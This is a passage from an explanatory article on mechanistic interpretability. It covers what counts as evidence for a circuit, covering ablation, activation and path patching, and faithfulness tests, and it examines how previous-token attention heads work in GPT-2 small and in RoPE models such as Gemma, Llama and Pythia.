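# Simple circuit algorithms in language models: copying the previous token, detecting negated sentiment and other small examples

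## What is a circuit, and what counts as evidence for one?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the predictions improve. The weights encode the resulting procedure, which no programmer wrote. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work back from the weights to procedures that a person can follow. They usually explain these procedures in terms of circuits. A circuit is a set of the model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out an algorithm simple enough to state, such as copying the previous word forward or flipping an expected sentiment after "not".

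The idea of a circuit comes from research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described circuits as subgraphs of a network, with features as the nodes and weights as the edges, and read small algorithms such as curve detection off those weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Much of the vocabulary below comes from that paper.

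### From text to prediction

Before text reaches the model, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. For example, the name "Ralph" is often a single token after a space, but at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space before it, it splits into "R" and "alph".

Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector, the token's embedding, is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the stream is a running sum:

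$$x_i^{\text{final}} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{output at } i) + \sum_{\text{MLP layers}} (\text{output at } i)$$

The residual stream does no processing of its own. Whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component writes the negative of it, so two components many layers apart can connect directly.

Layers come in two types, attention layers and MLP layers, and they alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads side by side, and these heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of one head as two formulas:

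$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at the current position, $x_j$ is the stream at that position or an earlier one, and $d_h$ is the head's internal width, often 64 or 128. The first formula scores every available position, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The second transforms the vectors at those positions and adds them up in proportion to the weights.

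The matrix $W_{QK}$ appears only in the first formula and $W_{OV}$ only in the second, so the two halves of a head can be analyzed separately. The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head reads, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what it copies from there and how it writes it. ("Circuit" has a narrower sense here, since each is half of a single head.) In some of the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a head's QK circuit makes it attend from the token "R" back to an earlier " Ralph", and its OV circuit raises the score of "alph".

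An MLP layer processes each position separately, computing $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$. $W_{\text{in}}$ compares the stream $x$ at that position with a long list of patterns, the nonlinear function $g$ turns each match into a neuron's activation, and $W_{\text{out}}$ adds one vector per neuron, scaled by that activation. An MLP layer cannot read other positions directly, but it can respond to a combination of information that attention heads have brought together at one position.

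After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum and the final step is linear (if a rescaling step is held fixed), each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP layer and the original embedding. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually track the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

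### Features and sparse autoencoders

Components read and write vectors, so to explain a circuit we have to say what those vectors represent. Researchers usually assume that a recognisable property of the text, such as "negative sentiment", corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space, and they call this direction a feature. A neuron doesn't always correspond to one feature. Olah and colleagues, for example, found an image-model neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They proposed that networks fit in more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which they call superposition.

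A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes the common form. An encoder turns a model's internal vector $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat{h} = b + Dz$, where each column of $D$ is a feature direction and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises the error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ and a lack of sparsity in $z$, but it does not reward finding the features that the model itself uses. One concept can split across several SAE features, or a specialised feature can absorb part of a broader one, so a coefficient of zero does not prove that the information is missing from $h$. A researcher's label for a feature is also weak evidence of what the feature represents if it rests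 only on the examples that activate the feature most strongly.

### The three parts of a circuit claim

A circuit is a claim about which components are involved, how they are connected, and what algorithm they carry out. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer reads the sum of that copy and the embedding of "Peace". The algorithm is a conjunction that raises the logit of "Prize" if the previous token is "Nobel" and the current one is "Peace".

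A researcher could be right about the first part of such a claim and wrong about the others. The head and the neuron may both matter, but the head may write directly to the logits and the neuron may never read its output. Or the neuron may read the head's output but respond to any phrase about awards. Every claim also has a scope. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines a behaviour as a set of inputs and outputs on a specific dataset, and warns that an explanation that fits one dataset won't necessarily fit another.

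### Evidence without intervention

The easiest evidence to collect is a plot of a head's attention weights. If a head puts nearly all its weight on the preceding token across thousands of sentences, then its QK circuit favours that position on text of that kind. The plot doesn't show the effect of the OV circuit. A head can attend strongly to a token but write a vector that is too small to have any effect, or that no later component uses. Ferrando and colleagues report that raw attention weights are generally considered unfaithful explanations.

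A model's weights also provide evidence for a circuit. For a head in the first layer, multiplying out the matrices gives two tables. The first shows how strongly each token attends to every other token. The second shows how much attending to a given token raises the logit of every possible next token. The tables do not depend on a choice of prompts, and they can explain errors that look baffling from the model's behavior alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay", because two separate tables cannot represent an interaction among all three tokens.

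A table for 50,000 tokens has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers rely on summaries. For copying, Elhage and colleagues use the eigenvalues of the OV table. A positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises its own logits. They regard this as strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it supposedly copies. A weight of zero is ambiguous too, because another head may already perform the same function. Their models had at most two layers and no MLP layers. In a deeper model, a head reads whatever the earlier layers have written, so a table based on tokens alone no longer covers its input.

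A proposed algorithm also predicts intermediate values, which researchers can look for in the model. If a component should hold the sentiment of the sentence so far, a researcher can label a few thousand sentences and test whether the component's activation rises and falls with the labels, or train a small classifier (a probe) to predict the labels from the activation. Success shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) also describes the problem of a hidden common cause, in which an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both the activation and the output. If sentiment and topic always change together in the test sentences, correlation cannot distinguish between them.

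### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether the model uses a component, researchers change the component's output and let the rest of the model run. The crudest change is ablation. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation with the output from a different input. The later layers may never have received zeros in that place, so some of the damage from zero ablation can come from the unfamiliar input. Mean ablation is milder, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports the objection that it can also take a model out of its normal range, and that it removes variation the model may depend on.

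A component can matter even if ablating it has little effect. Some models contain backup heads, which contribute little until another head is ablated and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the ablation's effect. A large effect can also have several explanations. If ablating a head ruins the completion of "The Colosseum is in", the head may process landmarks, statements of fact, or English text in general.

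Activation patching narrows this down by using a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and save the component's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information of interest.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, with the saved clean output in place of the component's own.

Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the corrupted prompt names a landmark that stands in neither Paris nor Rome, and the measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Say that this difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt, 0.5 on the corrupted one, and 3.3 after a patch to a single head. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the gain from the patch by the whole gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

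$$\frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = \frac{2.8}{3.5} = 80\%$$

The patch recovers 80% of the difference, so the head matters for this choice on these prompts. **The score does not show which algorithm the head runs.** The head might look up the city, or it might carry the landmark's name to the last position, where a later MLP layer looks up the city. It might also pass along an answer that an earlier layer had already worked out, since its clean output depends on everything upstream of it. Any of these could give 80%, and two heads in a chain could each score 80% on their own. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the search for the parts that matter localisation, and say that it "does not consider what computations they perform".

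The number also depends on the experimental setup. A patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit for "Rome" more than the logit for "Paris" and look like a recovery, so it helps to check the two separately. The method of corrupting the prompt also matters. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the landmark for another with adding random noise to its embedding. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the MLP layers two to five times as high as the swap did. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it does not normally enter.

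The components found also depend on the direction of patching. The three-run procedure above is denoising, which puts clean outputs into a corrupted run to test what is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted outputs into a clean run to test what is necessary to maintain it. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, with random words as the corrupted prompt, denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the copy of "Nobel" has no effect while "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Denoising works better when either of two components can do the job alone, because noising one leaves the other working.

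Researchers can patch a single feature direction instead of a whole component, but even a successful patch can mislead them. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample in which the patched direction combines two others. The first tracks the concept without affecting the output, while the second can affect the output but is normally inactive. The patch carries a signal from the first to the second, so the answer changes by a route that the model did not use before the patch.

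### Path patching

In ordinary patching, the altered output reaches every later component. Path patching, which Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, alters only what one chosen later component receives. This is possible because each component's input from the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can replace one term of the sum for the chosen component and leave everything else alone.

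Suppose heads A and B both affect the logits, and B comes after A. A might act only through B, or it might write to the logits directly while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching whole heads gives the same result in both cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the logits distinguishes them. This provides evidence for the connections in a proposed circuit, but doesn't show what the vector passed along the path represents.

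### Running the circuit alone

All of these tests work on a few parts at a time. To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. This is faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a standard formula, in which $m$ is a measure such as the average logit difference, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit run alone and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated:

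$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else left running. A perfect circuit then scores 0, because nothing outside it can perform the task. A further criterion, minimality, requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary parts. Many authors do not try to show this.

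Comparing a circuit with random ones helps, because any large enough set of components will preserve some of the model's behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scores higher than all of its random sets. A circuit can also score higher than the full model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 heads run alone reaches a margin of 0.89 on one kind of prompt, compared with 0.55 for the intact model. A high score also doesn't rule out that a different set of components would do as well. Joshi and colleagues accept circuit ablations as evidence of an effect on the tested prompts, but don't claim that they identify a unique location for the behaviour.

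Faithfulness also doesn't test the proposed algorithm, because the remaining components could produce the right output in some other way. Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests the algorithm by replacing activations inside the circuit with activations from other prompts that the algorithm treats as equivalent. For "Nobel Peace Prize", the copy of "Nobel" could come from a prompt in which a random word follows "Nobel", and the embedding of "Peace" from one in which a random word precedes "Peace". If the circuit works by detecting both tokens, the model should still answer "Prize". Few circuits pass this test easily. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained models with most weights set to zero so that their circuits would be simple, and found even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions much harder to meet than a mean-ablation test.

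## How does an attention head copy the previous token?

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one and copies information about it forward. In "rock and", the head at the position of "and" reads from the position of "rock" and adds a vector to the residual stream at "and" that roughly represents "the token before this one was 'rock'". A later component can then respond to the combination of "rock" and "and" by raising the logit of "roll". Copying this information is different from raising the logit of "rock", which would push the model towards "rock and rock".

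The copy has to differ from the ordinary embedding of "rock". If the OV circuit added that embedding unchanged, the stream at "and" would hold the sum of the two tokens' embeddings, which is the same sum the stream would hold at "rock" in "and rock". In the two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied, one first-layer head puts almost 100% of its attention on the previous token. They describe the output of such a head as a vector for "[A] is previous", where [A] is the token it attends to. In their model, only the QK circuits receive position information, so position can affect where the head attends, but the head cannot copy it.

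A model needs this operation because the stream at "and" initially contains nothing about the rest of the text, and other heads may bring in earlier tokens without their order. *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2* describes six heads whose combined output is close to an unordered list of the previous 50 or so tokens. Such a list can contain "dog", "bites" and "man" without showing who bit whom. The model also needs order when the tokenizer splits a word, since it has to join "R" to "alph" before it can treat them as a name. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, also rely on the copied information.

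In 2019, Clark and colleagues reported heads of this kind in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. That same year, Voita and colleagues found that some heads in translation models attend to a neighbouring token.

### How GPT-2 small finds the previous token

To attend to the previous token, a head needs information about token positions. The attention formula doesn't provide this, because it treats the available positions as an unordered set. If two earlier tokens swap places but keep the same vectors, each keeps the same attention weight. The position information has to come from the vectors themselves or from an extra term in the attention score.

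GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, encodes a token's position by adding a position vector to the token's embedding. It learns one position vector for each of the 1,024 positions in its context during training. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* shows that, when plotted along their three most important directions, these vectors wind around like a spring, with neighbouring positions next to each other.

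A follow-up post from August 2023 argues that GPT-2 small does not use the helix as a lookup table, in which the query at position 58 would point at the vector for position 57. Replacing the position vectors in each group of ten consecutive positions with their average leaves the model's output almost unchanged. Given a prompt to repeat "apple orange", the model still assigns more than 99% probability to "apple" as the first word, and it switches to "orange" if the two words are swapped. A model that located tokens by these averaged vectors alone could not distinguish their order. The attention patterns of the main previous-token heads also barely change. Performance starts to break down only at groups of 50 to 100.

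The remaining source of order is the causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. A first-layer head that spreads its attention evenly over these positions averages 20 vectors at position 20 and 21 at position 21, so its output changes gradually through the text, even where neighbouring position vectors are identical. GPT-2 small has heads that could do this. *positional kernels of attention heads* classes one first-layer head as close to uniform, another as decaying slowly with distance and a third as local.

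To isolate the resulting signal, one can feed the model a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtract the average from the residual stream at a chosen layer. This leaves only what varies with position, and the result is nearly the same for any repeated token. These later position vectors also form a helix, which occupies almost the same three dimensions as the original one but has a quite different shape.

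Early previous-token heads, such as head 2 in layer 2 (L2H2, counting from zero), appear to use this second helix as follows:

1. The query at the current position lines up with the direction in which the helix is running at that point. Among nearby positions, later ones therefore get higher scores.
2. The head gives a lower score to tokens that match the current token, which includes the current token itself.
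3. The causal mask removes all future positions.
4. The previous token now has the highest remaining score, so the softmax gives it the most weight.

A query that points along the helix separates neighbouring positions better than one that points at the target position. On a circle of radius 1 with steps of 0.1 radians, a query pointing at the target scores it only 0.005 above its neighbours, while a query pointing along the curve separates neighbours by about 0.1, twenty times as much. The larger margin matters because token embeddings and other components also write into these directions and add noise.

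In an invented example, the current token is at position 4, and the rising scores for positions 1 to 5 are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mask removes position 5, and lowering the current token's score by 3 takes it from 4 to 1. The softmax then assigns 8%, 22%, 61% and 8% of the attention to positions 1 to 4, so the previous token, at position 3, gets most of the attention but not all of it.

If the third and fourth tokens are the same word, though, the penalty applies to both. The attention score for position 3 falls to 0, and that position gets 7% of the attention, while position 2 gets 53%. If this account is right, previous-token heads should go wrong on doubled words. The cleanest previous-token head in GPT-2 small does have trouble when two consecutive tokens are identical.

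The cleanest previous-token head in GPT-2 small is L4H11. By a loose standard the model has many such heads, since in 69 of its 144 heads the offset that gets the most attention on average is one token back. But the margin varies widely: in L2H2 and L3H3, the offset with the second most attention gets about a third as much as the previous token, while in L4H11 it gets about 1% as much.

Before the mask and softmax, L4H11 also has unusually high scores at the previous token, whereas six earlier heads, including L2H2 and L3H3, have unusually low scores at the current token. A head can only compare what is in the residual stream at two positions, so a high score at exactly one token back suggests that earlier layers have already marked that token. If L2H2 has copied something from position 57 to position 58, L4H11 at position 58 can attend to the position that matches the copy. On this account,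 L4H11 combines the earlier heads' noisy signals into a clean one.

Several interventions support parts of this story:

- **Averaging the second helix.** Averaging the later position vectors in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damages that head's pattern. Doing the same just before L4H11 causes little damage. This fits the claim that L2H2 works out the order from position while L4H11 mostly reads what others have worked out.
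- **Blocking early attention.** Preventing every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts L4H11's pattern, even with the original position vectors intact. The block removes the drifting averages and the output of the earlier previous-token heads at the same time, so it doesn't show which of them L4H11 depends on.
- **Editing L4H11.** Asked to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", GPT-2 small puts 99% on "turtle" after "ninja". The edit makes L4H11 read "ninja" as the token before "pirate" and doubles the head's output. The model then puts 65% on "pirate" and 26% on "turtle".

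The last of these is the best evidence about how the model uses the head's output, since changing the apparent previous token changes the prediction in the expected direction. But the edit has little effect unless the head's output is doubled. Later layers probably also read the same information from the earlier heads, and the doubling may take the model outside its normal range. The evidence for the link from the six heads to L4H11 comes from attention patterns and the averaging test. Path patching those connections would test the link directly.

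The weights give some support to the link from L4H11 to later heads. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) measured the overlap between each head's output and what three of GPT-2 small's induction heads compare in their QK circuits. L4H11 had the largest overlap of any earlier head for all three.

Li explains the first half of the mechanism differently. He suggests that models with learned position vectors can build a previous-token head by matching the vectors of adjacent positions, which are similar to each other. Matching is symmetric, because position 57 resembles 58 exactly as much as 58 resembles 57, and the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2 small do have QK matrices that look like matching. However, matching the original vectors does not easily explain the averaging test, in which L4H11's pattern stays almost intact after ten positions have become identical. A head that matches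 copied content against its source might have a similar profile. But removing the asymmetric part of L4H11's QK matrix raises the model's loss on repeated sequences by about 50%, so symmetric matching of any kind is not the whole mechanism.

### What one head can do in principle

GPT-2 small spreads the work over several layers. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that a single head cannot do it alone without position information. Their example is a start marker followed by the same token twice. The second and third positions hold identical vectors, so the head gives them equal scores and therefore equal weights. These two weights add up to less than 1, so each is below one half, and the head cannot put nearly all its attention on the previous token.

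The proof covers one head acting on raw token embeddings. A stack of layers can recover token order from the causal mask, as GPT-2 small seems to do when its position vectors are averaged, and Barbero and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

A toy model in *Sparse attention 4*, a 2026 blog post, has the same limit. It fails to learn the previous-token task without position vectors and learns it reasonably well with them. After training, the position vector for the previous token lies on the opposite side of zero from those for the current token and the two tokens further back. The learned QK matrix gives a negative score to two vectors on the same side and a positive score to two on opposite sides, so only the previous token gets a positive score from the current one. Like L2H2, the toy model lowers the scores of positions whose vectors resemble the current position's vector.

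Heads can also use position information to attend to tokens at other offsets. In *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, Svete and Cotterell (2024) prove that a transformer can exactly reproduce any n-gram model, which predicts each symbol from the n − 1 symbols before it. For a 4-gram model they use three heads, one for each preceding symbol the model uses, and they show that extra layers can replace some heads.

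The proof assumes hard attention, which gives all the weight to the best-scoring positions, or sparse attention, which can give some positions a weight of exactly zero. It does not cover ordinary softmax attention, which gives every position a nonzero weight. Svete and Cotterell also set the model's parameters by hand, so the theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training finds them.

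### Rotary position encoding

Many newer models, including the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead of adding position vectors to the residual stream. RoPE makes the attention score depend directly on the distance between two tokens.

The head turns the vector at the current position $i$ into a query and the vector at each available position $j$ into a key. RoPE rotates both, and the score is the dot product of the results. RoPE treats the query as a list of two-dimensional arrows and rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to $i$, then does the same to the key using $j$. Each pair of dimensions rotates at its own speed $g_k$. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian.

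Rotating two arrows by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so only the difference between the rotations matters. With $d = i - j$ for the distance back to the key, the score is

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_k A_k \cos(g_k d - \varphi_k)$$

where $A_k$ is the product of the two arrows' lengths and $\varphi_k$ is the angle between them before rotation. In general both depend on the tokens. A purely positional head needs them to be the same for every pair of tokens, so that only $d$ is left.

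Barbero and colleagues construct a previous-token head by giving every token the same query and making every key equal to that query turned by one step. Then $\varphi_k = g_k$, and each term becomes $A_k \cos(g_k(d-1))$. Every cosine reaches its maximum at $d = 1$, the previous token. Turning the keys by $r$ steps instead gives a head that attends $r$ tokens back.

Take two frequencies, one fast and one ten times slower, each with $A_k = 1$:

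$$\text{score}(d) = \cos(d-1) + \cos(0.1(d-1))$$

| Distance back | Fast term | Slow term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 1 (previous token) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 4 | −0.99 | 0.96 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.79 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.31 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

The fast term accounts for nearly all of the score difference between the previous token and its neighbours, because the slow term hardly changes between distances 0 and 2. But the fast arrow completes a full turn about every 6.3 tokens, so by distance 7 its term is back at 0.96. The fast term alone would leave a gap of only 0.04 between the previous token and the one seven back, and the slow term widens it to 0.21. At distance 45 the fast term is within 0.0002 of its maximum, and only the slow term lowers the score. At distance 64 both terms are near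 their maximum again, so a further frequency is needed to distinguish that position from the previous token.

Strictly, the proof needs only one frequency. A rotation of 1 radian per token never returns exactly to its starting angle, so the previous token always scores highest, and longer query and key vectors can widen its lead until the softmax gives it almost all the weight. But the vectors would have to be impractically long. With both frequencies in the example and every score multiplied by 10, the previous token gets about 8.5 times the weight of the token seven back. With the fast frequency alone, the multiplier would have to exceed 13,000 to give the previous token the same advantage over the token 45 back.

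### What trained RoPE models do

The construction proves that such a head is possible, but not that trained models contain one. Barbero and colleagues examined Gemma 7B, a Google model from 2024. Most of its heads rely mainly on slow frequencies, which change little with distance and so suit comparisons of meaning. Two heads in the first layer stood out for their use of fast frequencies. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token.

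Barbero and colleagues tested the resemblance by comparing each score with the highest value it could have, given the lengths of the query and the key. A head that followed the construction exactly would reach that limit at the previous token. On a short input, Gemma's previous-token head reaches between 18% and 45% of it, while the head that attends to the current token reaches about 70% to 80% of its own limit. They call the learned mechanism very similar to their construction. For the previous-token head the match looks fairly loose, and they point out that its key has to incorporate a more complicated rotation. The match doesn't need to be exact, however, because the previous token scores at least 10 points above the current one throughout, which gives it more than 20,000 times as much weight after the softmax.

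Gemma 7B also has a head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. The head uses fast frequencies to pick out the previous position and a slow frequency to attend to the start marker by default. On text full of contractions, a plot of its attention would sometimes look like that of an ordinary previous-token head.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, extended the search to Gemma 7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In texts of 6,000 tokens, they looked for heads that give an average of at least 10% of their attention to the token at one fixed offset. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the previous token less than 0.2% on average, so 10% is well above chance, but a much weaker standard than the near-total attention of a head like L4H11. All three models had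 heads that met the 10% threshold at offsets below five.

To test whether these heads respond to content, Cheng and colleagues replaced the texts with random tokens. For most of the heads, the average attention to the fixed offset stayed above half its original level, and it was generally as high as before or higher. The patterns persist because, before rotation, the queries, the keys or both are nearly the same vector for every token, which is close to what the construction requires.

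The head computes nearly the same query for different tokens, such as "rock" and "and", and models achieve this in different ways. In the first layer of Gemma 7B and Llama3-8B, the token embeddings share a large common component, and the head's weights pick out that component and mostly discard the rest. In Qwen2.5-7B, a large constant added to every query or key outweighs the differences between tokens. Once the queries and keys are nearly constant, the score reduces to a sum of cosines with fixed heights and starting angles, and the fast and medium frequencies combine to produce the peak at the previous token. Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent produces such heads in a shallow transformer, provided that its embeddings share a common direction and its RoPE frequencies meet a certain condition. This is a stronger result than constructing such a head by hand, but it applies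 only to that simplified model.

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) tests the role of frequencies by controlling which ones a head can use on tasks that depend only on position or only on token identity. It finds that access to particular frequencies determines how accurate the heads are. It also proves that, under its definitions, no head can be both positional and symbolic.

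The most direct causal test in full-sized models comes from Li, who removed the part of the score that distinguishes one direction from the other. In the worked example, the identity

$$\cos(d-1) = \cos(1)\cos(d) + \sin(1)\sin(d)$$

splits the fast term in two. The cosine part is the same for a token one step back and one step ahead, and the sine part has opposite signs for them. Dropping the sine part from both frequencies leaves a score of 1.54 for the current token and 1.28 for the previous one, so the peak moves to the wrong place.

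Li made this change to one head at a time in three RoPE models and measured the loss on the second copy of a repeated random sequence, where a low loss means that the model continues the copy well. In each model, the head with the largest effect was one of the two strongest previous-token heads:

| Model | Head | Rank among previous-token heads | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | L5H2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
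| Pythia-1.4B | L1H11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | L14H26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Between 92% and 99% of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. These heads include the other strong previous-token heads, which may compensate for one another. Llama's highest-ranked previous-token head is in layer 0, which Li suggests is too early to supply the induction heads.

Copies of two Pythia models saved during training show when previous-token heads form. In both models, the head that becomes the previous-token head gives 37% of its attention to the previous token at step 512 and 95% at step 1,000. The models also learn to continue repeated sequences between these steps. Before then, the weights do not show which head will take on this role.

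Li also trained small two-layer models under a penalty that suppressed the sine part from the start, with five runs for each condition. The models still learned the task and developed a strong previous-token head, but took about 1.4 times as long. Without the sine part, the score must be the same one step back and one step ahead. The causal mask then removes the token ahead, which leaves the previous one.

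## Does one head copy the previous token, or do several share the work?

One head usually stands out as a model's best previous-token head, but other heads also attend to the previous token more weakly. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scored heads on random sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once. Three heads scored far above the rest for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, but the scores for previous-token heads fell off gradually, with no obvious cutoff.

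The weaker heads might be backups, copy different information, or hardly matter. Heads also may not be the right unit to count. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) points out that researchers have found the functions of individual heads "in pre-defined contexts", so a head may have other functions too. Of two papers from spring 2026, one counts whole heads and the other splits the weights into pieces that can span several heads.

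### Counting whole heads

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looks for circuits in three steps:

1. Rank the heads by how much their output varies with the text. Xu collects a head's output at one position over many prompts, estimates how many directions those outputs spread across, and adds up this number over the course of training. A value near 1 means that the head writes in the same direction whatever the prompt.
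2. Screen all heads for a particular attention pattern, such as attention to the previous token.
3. Ablate the heads that pass. As controls, ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and then every head in those layers.

The first step alone can't identify previous-token heads. In models with about a billion active parameters, it mostly finds general-purpose heads in the first two layers, so the counts below come from the screen.

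The screen uses a measure called selectivity. For a context of $T$ tokens with $k$ target positions, Xu defines it as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

With 256 tokens and one target, a head that put all its attention on the previous token would score 255. But Xu reports a score of 98 million for one head, so this formula can't have produced the results. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu divides by the attention the head gives to an average non-target position, and that ratio has no upper limit. By that measure, a head with 60% of its attention on the previous token scores about 380, and a head with 99% scores about 25,000.

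Xu counts a head as part of the previous-token circuit if its selectivity is at least 100 and no other pattern scores higher. On the second version of the measure, a head can reach 100 with about 28% of its attention on the previous token. Eight of the 128 heads in Pythia 1B pass, as do nine of the 256 in OLMo 1B and eight of the 256 in OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion for each token.

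In each of three smaller models, Xu finds a single extremely selective head and suggests that training compresses the operation into one nearly perfect head. In Pythia 410M that head is L5H2, where Li's edit also had the largest effect. The larger models fit this idea less well, since Pythia 1B has two heads with scores above a million and the top three heads in OLMoE score within a factor of 2.5 of one another.

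To test their effect, Xu zeroed the output of all eight or nine heads and gave the models a copying task. Each of the task's 2,000 sequences contains random filler, a pair of tokens A and B, more filler, and then A again. The correct continuation is B, and induction heads need information from previous-token heads to predict it.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random heads removed instead |
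|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

This is the expected result if these heads provide input to the induction heads, but the zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. The intact models almost always fail at this task, and OLMo 1B gets only about 20 of the 2,000 sequences right. In OLMoE, removing random heads causes most of the same drop in accuracy. The figures in the last column are also identical to those Xu gives for a separate test on three or four induction heads per model, so they may not be a matched control for this ablation. Random controls can also be very noisy. In another test on Pythia 1B, accuracy after removing random heads ranged from 0.65% to 36% over nine draws, and Xu could not find a consistent explanation.

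Removing eight heads together also doesn't show how they divide the work. Xu removed three previous-token heads one at a time from a 124-million-parameter model with 16.1% accuracy on the copying task, and each removal lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. This could be because the other two heads compensate when one is removed. But Xu did not include L6H9, the model's most selective previous-token head, in the test, so the three may just matter less than L6H9.

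Xu found clearer evidence that heads share the work for a different operation, in a 51-million-parameter model trained to retrieve a codeword from earlier in the text. Removing four heads together cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing the most important one alone cut it only to 60%. Xu trained this model from six random starting points, and the main heads for the task were sometimes in the first layer and sometimes in the last few layers.

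### Splitting the weights into pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do not assume that the head is the natural unit. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

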